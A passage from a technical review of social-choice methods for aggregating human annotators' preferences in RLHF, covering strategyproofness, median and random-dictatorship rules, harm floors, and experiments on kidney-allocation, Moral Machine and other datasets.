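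The training method now takes in rankings and returns a response, so it acts as a voting rule. If nobody can gain by lying to it and it makes no use of chance, then by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either have a dictator or limit the possible winners to two responses.

In both cases, the method can choose a response worth far less in total than the best one. Suppose person 1 is the dictator and ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. Response b is worth about 1 to each person, or about k in total, but the method chooses a, which is worth 1 to person 1 and almost nothing to anyone else. Now suppose instead that only two responses can win, and everyone's top two choices are other responses. The winner is then worth almost nothing to anyone.

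For methods that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which each person has a different favourite and everyone ranks the same compromise second. A random dictatorship never picks the compromise, so it again achieves about 1/k of the best welfare. Their proof assumes that a strategyproof random rule can combine only dictatorships and two-winner rules, but Gibbard's theorem also permits a rule that picks a person at random and tosses a coin between that person's first and second choices. This rule picks the compromise half the time, so it achieves more than half of the best welfare in their example.

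A longer version of the example deals with such rules. Suppose each person has 99 favourites of their own, all worth nearly 1 to them and almost nothing to others, and ranks the compromise 100th, also at nearly 1. A strategyproof rule that uses only rankings and treats all responses alike can't give a response more probability than those ranked above it on every ballot's own list, so the compromise gets at most about 1%. With ten people, the rule then achieves about 11% of the best welfare, and longer lists of favourites bring this down towards 10%. (Methods that also use the strength of preferences would need a further argument.)

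The limit of 1/k is also achievable. If utilities can't be negative, a random dictatorship that picks each person with equal probability gives everyone their favourite at least 1/k of the time, so it achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare. With 1,000 annotators, that guarantees only 0.1% of the best welfare. Kim and colleagues cite this work when they call strict strategyproofness too restrictive and instead limit how much a group can gain.

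### A majority vote on each feature

The median rule is easiest to understand when the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose there are two features, and the policy can set the average amount of each anywhere between −1 and 1. Three people have the weights in the first three rows below.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Person 2 | −1 | 3 |
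| Person 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Average if person 2 reports −100 for the first feature | −32.3 | 0.67 |
| Median if person 2 reports −100 for the first feature | 1 | 1 |

With honest reports, the averages and the medians are all positive, so a policy trained on either sets both features to 1. Person 2 gets a utility of −1 + 3 = 2. If the developer uses averages, person 2 can report −100 for the first feature, though −4 would be enough, and the policy then sets that feature to −1. Person 2's utility rises to 4, while the three people's total utility falls from 4 to 0.

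If the developer uses medians, the lie has no effect. For the first feature, person 1 reports 1 and person 3 reports 2, so the median stays between 1 and 2 whatever person 2 reports.

Only the sign of each median matters here, because the best policy sets a feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative. With an odd number of annotators, the median is positive exactly when most of them report a positive weight, so the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. An annotator can't gain by lying, because changing their vote would either leave the result the same or reverse an outcome they like.

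### Why the features must vary independently

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature amounts a policy can achieve form a box, meaning that the policy can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the ranges of the others. The proof of the 1/k limit depends on a case where this assumption fails, because each response has its own feature and a policy can supply more of one feature only by supplying less of another.

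The box also restricts the preferences people can have, much as single-peakedness does on a line. With two features set to 1 or −1, there are four outcomes, and a person's worst outcome is always the opposite of their best, so nobody can rank (1, 1) first and (−1, −1) second. Gibbard's theorems assume that people can have any ranking, so they don't apply.

If the features can't vary independently, a single annotator can steer the median rule. Suppose response a has one unit of the first feature, b has one unit of the second, c has neither, and no response has both.

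| Weight on | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Person 3 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Median if person 1 reports 0 for the second feature | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With honest reports, the policy gives b, which is worth 0.7 to person 1. If person 1 lies, the policy gives a, which is worth 1 to them. Adding a response with one unit of both features completes the box. The policy then gives that response whether or not person 1 lies, so they gain nothing by lying.

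Real responses often look more like the first case. A reply can't be both very short and very thorough, for example, and the thousands of features in a language model's internal representation need not vary independently. A developer might do better with a few hand-picked features, such as formality and the use of humour, but would then ignore whatever else annotators care about.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy causes another problem, because it makes the size of the median matter as well as its sign. Suppose three people give a feature weights of 1, 0.1 and −1, and the starting policy is equally likely to give a response with a feature value of 1 or one with a value of −1. At β = 1, training on the true median of 0.1 makes the policy give the first response 55% of the time. If the middle person claims a weight of 1, the median rises to 1 and the policy gives that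 response 88% of the time. The middle person slightly prefers the first response, so they benefit from exaggerating. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse has no such penalty.

### What an annotator can still gain

In practice a developer has to infer the weights from a limited number of answers. Like multi-party RLHF, the method draws a confidence region of plausible weights around each annotator's estimated weights. The region is narrower in directions where the annotator's comparisons differed more.

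Next, the method considers every median that could result from taking one plausible set of weights for each annotator. It scores a policy by

min over plausible medians m of (m · average features of the policy)

and chooses the policy with the highest score. This is the same pessimism as in multi-party RLHF.

With pessimism, an annotator can again gain a little by lying. Suppose the same three people have weights of 1, 0.1 and −1 on a single feature, and each estimate is exactly right but has a margin of 0.4 on either side. The plausible medians run from −0.3 to 0.5. Because the median could be positive or negative, the policy leaves the feature at zero. If the middle person answers as someone with a weight of 1 would, the plausible medians run from 0.6 to 1.4. The policy then sets the feature to 1, and the middle person gains 0.1.

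Kleine Buening and colleagues limit such gains. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i gains no more from lying than a constant times

κ(i) × √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

The square root describes the estimation error, which grows with the number of features d and falls as annotators answer more comparisons. The number of annotators k has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm.

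The other factor, κ(i), measures how well annotator i's comparisons cover all possible policies. Let x be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison, and Σ(i) the average of x xᵀ over the annotator's comparisons. If z is a policy's average features, then

κ(i) = max over policies of √( zᵀ Σ(i)⁻¹ z )

A policy has poor coverage if it combines features in a way that the comparisons rarely tested. Suppose the two features are warmth and detail. In 99% of an annotator's comparisons, one response has one more unit of both than the other. In the remaining 1%, it has one more unit of warmth and one less of detail. We can learn a lot from the answers about how much the annotator values warmth and detail together, but very little about how they would trade one for the other. The coverage figure is about 1 for the policy with high warmth and high detail, and 10 for the policy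 with high warmth and low detail, so κ is 10. To make up for that, the annotator would have to answer 100 times as many comparisons.

The median rule's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy, while ordinary guarantees for RLHF require them to cover only the best one. If the method knew an annotator's weights exactly, honesty would be that annotator's best strategy. So an annotator can gain no more by lying than they would lose, if honest, from the method having to estimate their weights. That loss depends on how well the data cover the policy the method would choose if it knew those weights. But that policy also depends on everyone else's reports, which could be anything, so the data have to cover every policy.

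The requirement is weaker if honesty only has to be an annotator's best strategy when everyone else is honest. The data then need to cover only the policy that results from honest reports. In the example, if that policy has high warmth and high detail, the figure is 1 instead of 10. Annotators can't change the coverage by lying, because coverage depends only on which responses they compare.

The method requires a lot of data even with good coverage. With 1,000 features, 100 annotators and δ = 0.05, each annotator would have to answer about 100,000 comparisons to bring the square root down to 0.1. With ten features, about 1,800 would be enough. The constant can also be large. One factor in it is about 5 if rewards range up to 1 in size, but about 150 if they range up to 5, because nearly certain answers reveal little about how strong a preference is.

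The March 2025 version of the paper includes no experiments. It also gives no efficient way to search all the plausible medians, and this search could be difficult with many features.

### How much welfare the policy loses

A second bound compares the policy with the one that maximises average utility. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of average utility is at most a constant times

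√( d log(k/δ) / k ) + k × C* × √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the average, which should shrink as the number of annotators grows. The second accounts for errors in estimating people's weights. C* is the coverage of the best policy by the annotator whose comparisons cover it least. Both bounds also hold for multi-step tasks if the features are averaged over the situations the policy encounters.

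With a fixed number of comparisons per person, adding annotators makes the second term worse. To keep it the same with ten times as many annotators, each would have to answer 100 times as many comparisons. This is probably a weakness of the proof, which adds up the effects of all k annotators' errors. If every estimate of a weight is off by at most 0.1, their median is also off by at most 0.1, regardless of the number of annotators.

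Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the bound also holds if annotators exaggerate without changing the sign of any weight, since exaggeration only protects the correct sign from estimation error. It does protect the sign of the median weight, but the average weight may have the opposite sign. If the three weights in the earlier example were 1, 0.1 and −5, the middle person's lie would still move the feature from 0 to 1, and average utility would fall from 0 to −1.3.

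### When more annotators make the result worse

The first term of the bound relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen in every population. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and gives an average utility of 0.6. But the median is −1, so the median rule sets the feature to −1 and gives an average utility of −0.6. Even if the developer learns everyone's weights exactly, asking more people makes this outcome more certain.

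| Annotators, drawn at random | Chance that the policy sets the feature to −1 | Expected average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −0.12 |
| 11 | 75% | −0.30 |
| 101 | 98% | −0.58 |

The March 2025 version assumes only that annotators' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and this population meets that condition. The proof bounds the chance that at least half of the annotators' weights lie more than a given distance to one side of the average. This bound works only if well under half of the population lies more than that distance to that side. Here, 60% of people lie 1.6 below the average, so the bound fails for any distance smaller than 1.6.

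In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still state that the policy converges to the optimal one as the numbers of annotators and samples increase, given appropriate policy coverage. Coverage doesn't solve the problem in this example, which already assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's weights, so the claim needs a further assumption about the population.

Symmetry in people's weights is enough if the weights cluster around the middle, but not if the population consists of two equal camps. Suppose half of people give a feature a weight of 1.2 and the other half give it −0.8. The average is 0.2, so the feature should be high, but either camp is equally likely to be the majority in an odd-sized random sample. The policy therefore gets the feature wrong half the time, however many people the developer asks. A sufficient condition is that, for every feature, a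 clear majority of the population gives it a weight with the same sign as the average.

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which each person reports a number and wants the estimate of the population average to be close to their number. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) found that people can manipulate the sample average but not the sample median. They also found that when the population is symmetric, other estimators that people cannot manipulate have a lower average squared error than the median.

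However, no strategyproof rule can avoid the loss in the 60/40 population. Each person wants the feature either as high or as low as possible, so if the outcome depended on how strong people said their preferences were, someone could gain by overstating or understating theirs. A strategyproof rule must therefore treat this population the same as one in which 60% have a weight of −3 and 40% have a weight of 1. The best policy sets the feature to 1 in the first population and to −1 in the second, so no strategyproof rule is right in both. A rule with payments can distinguish the two populations because people must pay to claim a strong preference.

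Ignoring extreme reports also has a drawback when questions have right answers. Hao and Duan analyzed the median theoretically as an alternative to their own scheme for weighting annotators by accuracy. Even if everyone is honest, the median never gives full weight to the most accurate annotator, so its average excess error doesn't fall to zero over time.

### A policy that everyone would reverse

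The 60/40 example depends on comparing one person's gains with another's losses. With three features, separate majority votes can produce a policy that is worse for everybody.

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Person 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The median rule sets all three features to −1, which gives each person a utility of −1. Setting all three to 1 would give each person a utility of 1. Each person would accept two small losses to get the feature they care about most, but the method doesn't account for trade-offs between features. The result would be the same with a million people of each type.

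Two people can both gain by trading votes. If persons 1 and 2 both report positive weights on the first two features, the policy sets those features to 1 and the third to −1. Persons 1 and 2 then get 3 each, and person 3 gets −5. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one person lying at a time.

However, such a deal requires trust. If person 2 keeps to it but person 1 goes back to answering honestly, only the first feature rises and person 1 gets 5. Person 2 has the same incentive to back out, and annotators who can't see each other's answers would find vote trading hard to enforce. Under the VCG payments, by contrast, two colluding groups could gain without either having a reason to back out.

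### Strategic reports and corrupted data

Other methods protect RLHF against bad labels regardless of why the labels are bad. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an adversary has tampered with a small share of the data and may have altered both the responses' features and the annotators' choices. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers, which might come from bias, ambiguous comparisons or poor annotator training. Its method made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of disturbance in experiments on robot control and text generation.

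These methods assume that most of the data are sound. An analysis of strategic behaviour must allow for every annotator lying, but it can assume that they lie only when they benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic annotator as answering exactly as some honest person with different weights would, so a search for outlying labels would not find the lies. The median rule tries to remove the motive for such lies instead of detecting them.

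The median is also a standard tool for limiting the effect of bad data, and the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likens less manipulable aggregation rules to the methods of robust statistics. Under the median rule, a saboteur who wants only to do damage has one vote on each feature, like anyone else. If a fifth of annotators are saboteurs who all vote the same way, they can reverse the result on any feature where fewer than 62.5% of the honest annotators agree. With averages, a single saboteur could do so by reporting a large enough weight.

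Like the payment rules, this protection fails if one person can register under several names, because each name gets a vote on every feature.

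## Deciding each query by vote or by a randomly chosen person

The median rule holds a separate vote on each feature of a response, so one annotator can steer it if the features don't vary independently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia, August 2026) proposes voting on queries instead. A query here is a prompt with two given responses, A and B, and the policy only has to choose between them, perhaps at random. Deciding which of two patients gets a kidney is one example. Even when the features of responses depend on each other, a policy can in principle answer each query either way, regardless of how it answers the others.

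### The impact vector

Each person again values a response by a weighted sum of its known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise what a policy does to people in its impact vector:

impact = average over queries of (features of A − features of B) × (probability of A − ½)

The vector has one number per feature, which shows how much more of that feature the policy delivers than a coin toss on every query would. A person's welfare, measured against the same baseline, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature.

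Suppose there are two equally common queries, and responses are judged on two features, detail and caution. In query 1, response A has four more units of detail than response B. In query 2, A has four more units of detail than B but four fewer of caution. Person 1 gives detail a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 0.5, and person 2 gives them weights of 1 and 3. Both prefer A in query 1. In query 2, person 1 prefers A by 4 − 2 = 2, while person 2 prefers B by 12 − 4 = 8.

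| Answers to queries 1 and 2 | Impact (detail, caution) | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (2, −1) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| A, B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 |
| A, coin toss | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the queries contribute (2, 0) and (2, −2), which average to (2, −1). Person 1's welfare is then 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Person 2 would be better off if the policy tossed a coin on both queries.

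The third row is exactly halfway between the other two in every column because welfare is linear in the impact vector. Welfare is not linear in the model's weights, however. Doubling a reward gap from one point to two raises the probability of the better response from 73% to 88%, so the improvement over a coin toss grows from 23 to 38 percentage points, which is less than double.

The impacts a policy can achieve form a convex shape, here a parallelogram whose corners are the four combinations of definite answers. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, and at least one corner is always optimal.

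### Votes that count only direction

The utilitarian policy in the example answers A, B. Person 1 can change this by reporting weights of 1 and −3. The average weights are then 1 and 0, so the policy answers A, A. Person 1's welfare rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and person 2's falls from 3 to −1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent this by reducing each person's report to a vote for A or B on every query. The developer can turn the votes into a probability of A by almost any rule, as long as an extra vote for A never lowers that probability and a unanimous vote settles the query. Person 1 now gains nothing by lying, because an honest report already counts as a vote for A in query 2.

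The general proof is short. A person's welfare is the average over queries of

(strength of their preference for A over B) × (probability of A − ½)

A person who prefers A on a query wants A's probability to be as high as possible, so they can do no better than vote for A. Their vote on one query doesn't affect any other query, so voting honestly on every query is best for them, whatever other people do.

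A developer could use majority rule, or require a two-thirds majority before the policy gives the riskier response. The policy could also give response A with probability equal to the share of people who vote for it. This is a random dictatorship, because it has the same effect as drawing a person at random for each query and giving the response they would choose. Drawing one person to decide every query gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each query. People need not have equal chances of selection, but the developer must fix the chances before anyone reports their preferences.

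As with the median rule, Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance doesn't apply here, because a person's worst combination of answers is always the opposite of their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe how strategyproof rules work in general. Each person in effect faces a menu of impacts that depends only on the other people's reports, and the rule picks that person's favourite from it. In the August version of the paper, they note that explicitly listing all such rules is a long-standing open problem, even for ordinary lotteries.

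Random dictatorship can also give a minority more influence than averaging people's weights, which Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for driverless cars in 2018. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton found that when a population has two groups, averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputed cases, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and both groups' weights have the same overall size. If each group cares about a different feature, the minority wins 26% of disputes. If the groups are mostly opposed, with weights 150 degrees apart, it wins only 13%. Under random dictatorship it would win 30% in both cases.

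The majority can also report weights that cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' reports are stable, meaning neither group could gain by changing its own. They mention random dictatorship as a strategyproof alternative, though it has serious shortcomings.

### One fixed model instead of a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model with fixed weights can have the same average effect as random dictatorship, without a separate model for each person or a lottery to choose between them.

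Suppose there is only one feature, and 70% of people want more of it while 30% want less. The two responses differ by one unit of the feature in query 1 and by two units in query 2. Under random dictatorship, the policy chooses the response with more of the feature 70% of the time on both queries. A Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.515 chooses it 63% of the time on query 1 and 74% on query 2. Both policies deliver the same average amount of the feature, so each person's average welfare is the same under either one.

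With one feature, such a weight exists because the impact rises steadily from its lowest possible value to its highest as the weight increases, taking each value in between exactly once. The theorem extends this to any number of features, except for impacts on the edge of the set of achievable impacts, as when everyone agrees on every query. No finite weights reach those exactly, but large enough weights come as close as the developer likes.

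### Standard training as a random annotator

The usual way of fitting a reward model to pooled labels already finds these weights. At the best fit, the gaps between predicted and actual choices cancel out for each feature:

average over queries of (feature difference) × (predicted share for A − actual share for A) = 0

The fitted model therefore has the same impact as a policy that picks a random annotator for each query and copies that person's choice. If labels split 70/30 on both queries in the one-feature example, the fitted weight is 0.515. The impacts are equal only if the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and the policy gives each response at the rate the fitted model predicts.

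If annotators always choose the response they prefer, copying a random annotator lets a random voter decide each query. Pooled RLHF is then strategyproof, and if every annotator provides an equal share of each query's labels, it is a random dictatorship.

When labels are noisy, annotators can gain by exaggerating, which means answering more consistently than they honestly would. Among 100 annotators, someone who chooses A 98% of the time instead of 73% raises the policy's probability of A by 0.25 percentage points, and exaggerating further always raises it a little more.

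This kind of lying does little harm to the rule itself. An annotator who exaggerates as much as possible picks their preferred response every time, and if everybody does so, the result is again strategyproof. But the developer loses information about how strongly people feel.

### Choosing within a pair and choosing the best of many

Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that RLHF follows Borda scores and gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. Their result and this one come from the same fitting condition, but they seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about how the policy uses the fitted scores.

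In the example population, 60% rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. If the policy receives one of the three possible pairs at random and copies a random annotator, it gives a 40% of the time, b 47% and c 13%, in proportion to their Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The fitted reward model produces the same totals. The table covers a policy that can instead always give the response with the highest score. It shows what happens if the majority values a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0 and considers reporting the ranking a, c, b.

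| | Honest reports | The 60% report a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair: how often the policy gives a, b, c | 40%, 47%, 13% | 40%, 27%, 33% |
| Random pair: majority's expected utility | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Highest score: response given | b | a |
| Highest score: majority's utility | 0.5 | 1 |

If the policy has to choose within random pairs, the lie hurts the majority, because the policy gives c more often when choosing between b and c. If the policy can give any of the three responses, it never has to choose between b and c alone, so lying about that pair removes b as a rival to a without hurting the majority.

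People can still gain by misreporting their preferences when pairs are chosen at random. Standard RLHF usually magnifies small differences in reward, so suppose the policy always gives the higher-scoring response in each pair. If everyone reports honestly, the majority gets an expected utility of 0.67. If half of the majority instead report the ranking a, c, b, then a's score rises above b's, b's score stays above c's, and the majority's expected utility rises to 0.83.

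So the reassuring result applies to a system that chooses between given options at the rates it learned. It does not cover a chatbot that writes its own responses and strongly favours the highest-scoring ones. According to the August version, misreporting is not a major issue for chatbots now, but it will probably matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

The result is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' proof that pooled comparisons can't reveal a random dictatorship over many responses. With only two options, the comparisons do show how many people favour each.

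### When a few people care a lot

Votes that ignore strength of preference can produce very poor results. Suppose 99 people prefer A by one unit and one person prefers B by 200. Always giving B would be best, and would raise total welfare by (200 − 99) / 2 = 50.5 compared with a coin toss. Random dictatorship gives A 99% of the time, which lowers total welfare by 49.5 compared with a coin toss. Majority rule always gives A and does slightly worse. If the one person preferred B by only 50 units, always giving A would be best, and random dictatorship would achieve 98% of the possible gain over a coin toss.

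Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever each person's chance of selection, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare for some populations. But Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis implies that random dictatorship with k people always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare if utilities are never negative.

The two results measure welfare from different zero points. If each person's less preferred response counts as zero, always giving B in the example yields a total of 200, and random dictatorship yields about half that. If the one person preferred B by 10,000 units, random dictatorship would yield 2% of the total from always giving B, and this share could never fall below 1%, however strong the preference. If a coin toss between the responses counts as zero, random dictatorship's total can be negative, so no minimum share is guaranteed.

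Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, get a third answer by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people's rankings are noisy. Random dictatorship's distortion is then finite but grows in proportion to the number of options. For example, if a few people value one of ten options highly and everyone else is indifferent, the indifferent people pick a favourite at random, so random dictatorship chooses the valuable option only about a tenth of the time. The distortion of the Borda and Copeland rules has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options.

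Like the median rule, random dictatorship can produce a policy that everyone would reverse. Suppose there are three people and three queries. Each person prefers A by 3 on one query, a different one for each person, and prefers B by 1 on the other two. Always giving A would leave each person 0.5 better off than a coin toss, in total over the three queries. Random dictatorship gives A only a third of the time, which leaves each person 0.17 worse off than a coin toss.

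### Harm floors

A developer can set a harm floor, a level below which nobody's welfare may fall, and choose the policy with the highest average welfare among those that meet it. Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, finding this policy is still a linear optimisation problem.

In the first example, the utilitarian policy gives person 1 a welfare of 0.5 and person 2 a welfare of 3. If the developer sets a floor of 0.8 for both people, the policy must answer A on query 2 some of the time. When it does so 30% of the time, person 1 gets 0.8, person 2 gets 1.8, and average welfare falls from 1.75 to 1.3.

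Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here, person 1 counts four times as much as person 2. At that ratio, the two answers to query 2 tie exactly, so the policy can mix them. The extra weight also gives the rate at which raising the floor lowers the average. Each 0.1 increase in person 1's floor lowers the average by 0.15.

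A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under coin-tossing, and some policy always meets it. The developer could instead limit each person's loss to a small fraction of their best possible welfare, or guarantee everyone at least what random dictatorship would give them. In the three-query example, the last guarantee would permit the policy that always gives A, which everybody prefers. The highest floor that everyone can reach at once is the max-min solution.

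The results of the max-min methods from 2024 can change if someone adds a constant to all of one group's rewards. Harm floors avoid this weakness because they depend only on differences between responses and use the coin toss as a common zero. That zero is rather arbitrary, though. If both responses to a query are terrible for someone, a policy that picks the slightly better one counts as helping them.

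Harm floors also give people a reason to lie. Suppose person 1 reports weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which are 80% of their true values. To bring their reported welfare up to the floor of 0.8, the policy has to give A on query 2 50% of the time instead of 30%. Person 1's true welfare rises from 0.8 to 1, and person 2's falls from 1.8 to 1. This lie would not work with a floor of zero, because shrinking all of someone's weights by the same proportion doesn't change whether their welfare is positive, but other lies still could.

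### Tests on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these rules on choices that real people had made:

- Kidney allocation: people chose between two patients described by five features, such as years waiting and expected years of life gained.
- Food distribution: 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme each made 45 choices about where a donation should go, based on seven features.
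- Moral Machine: participants in a large online study decided whom a driverless car should spare, with 20 types of character as features.
- Community Alignment: 2,387 annotators from five countries compared language models' responses. The researchers converted the text into 15 interpretable features.

They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices and calculated the welfare each rule would produce. The table shows how much of the best possible average welfare remained under a random dictatorship in which everyone was equally likely to be chosen. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who prefer each response, averaged over queries.

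| Dataset | Average majority margin | Share of best welfare kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 84.3% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 74.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 69.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 points | 58.2% |

Random dictatorship kept a larger share of welfare where people agreed more, as the theory predicts. That share equals the average majority margin, weighting each query by the average welfare at stake and counting the margin as negative if the majority's choice is worse on average. The share exceeds the plain average margin in all four datasets, so people tended to agree more on the queries that mattered most to average welfare.

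None of the datasets came close to the worst case, but a loss of 16% to 42% is a lot to give up for strategyproofness. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses partly to the fact that people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on whether a feature was good or bad and differed on how much it mattered. This doesn't explain the food result very well, since the loss there was larger than on Community Alignment, where people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. Two people who both want to help poor recipients and save travel time can still disagree on queries where those aims conflict.

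The Moral Machine result may overstate real disagreement, because large errors in estimating each person's weights add to the apparent differences between people. For a sample of 200 participants, weights estimated from part of a person's choices predicted the rest correctly only 60% of the time. The predictions were also badly overconfident, with an average loss of 1.005, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%.

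On the Community Alignment dataset, the utilitarian policy, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than tossing a coin would have. In this model, a policy harms people whose weights point away from its impact, so it tends to decide against them on the queries they care about. They lose more as the policy becomes more decisive. When choices were nearly free of noise, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly of the three in every dataset, and pooled RLHF came a distant second.

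Harm floors kept these losses within the chosen limit, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose towards zero. Most of this drop came from protecting a few annotators who would otherwise have been below the floor. If one of them left the dataset, the policy could move back towards the utilitarian one and everyone else would benefit. The same thing happened when the floor limited each person's loss to 5% of their own best possible welfare. A floor therefore gives a few people with unusual preferences a lot of influence, much as max-min welfare does.

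The evidence about who affects whom is weaker than the evidence about average welfare. The researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much including one person helps or harms another. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.46 for food distribution, 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine.

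### Fixed features and known queries

The theory assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same fixed features. If training adjusts only the last layer of a model, the guarantees apply exactly to the policies that layer can produce. If training also changes the model's internal representation, or if the features leave out something people care about, the guarantees are only approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues have not measured this error, and they don't claim that 15 features are enough for a real language model.

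They tested whether adding squared features, which let a feature's value level off or accelerate, would change the results. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. If people's preferences had this curved form, a utilitarian policy that treated them as linear would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of the possible welfare across the four datasets.

The theory also treats people's reported weights as exact. The median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues has to estimate them from a limited number of answers, which gives annotators a small reason to exaggerate. Voting on queries would have the same problem in practice. A developer would have to predict most people's votes from estimated weights, and would be less likely to get someone's vote wrong if that person answered more decisively.

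Finally, a developer needs to know how often the policy will face each query. In the harm-floor example, person 1 gets 0.8 when the two queries are equally common. If query 2 made up 90% of use, the same policy would give person 1 −0.16, which is below a floor of zero. A fixed model that imitates random dictatorship has a similar weakness, since it gives people the same welfare as random dictatorship only for the mix of queries it was built for. Holding an actual vote on each query is safer in this respect, because an honest vote is best on every query, however often it comes up.

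## What real annotators report, and whether their labels should decide

The methods so far treat an annotator's answer as an honest or false report of that person's preference. But people can also answer without having a preference, and their answer can depend on what they think the question is for.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known about this problem since at least 1964, when Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check training data for this problem before considering how to combine annotators' answers. An annotator may have no view and answer only to finish the task, make up a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task.

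Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20%) met this definition. In 44 cases the prompt, response and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected one made up on the spot. They had picked these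 cases for their large gaps, so the breakdown doesn't show how common each kind is.

The paper also states that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt. PRISM shows people up to four responses to the same prompt, so pairing those responses across its 8,011 conversations would give roughly 44,000 pairs. If the pairs were formed this way, the 56% mostly consists of cases where an annotator liked one answer better than another.

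Inconsistent scores also matter less than they seem to, because RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Someone who scores two responses 60 and 50 one day and 90 and 80 the next still prefers the first. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tested the consistency of comparisons by asking over 400 people, in several sessions, which of two patients should get a kidney. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time. They also said that more features of the patients mattered to them than their choices seemed to depend on. This is a reason to infer how much each feature matters to people from their choices instead of asking them.

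Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms asked for the same thing in different words. Most of the paired ratings (71%) were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same plan.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses only PluriHarms and a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

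inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from the whole pool, and took each group's majority vote on whether the harm rating was above 50.

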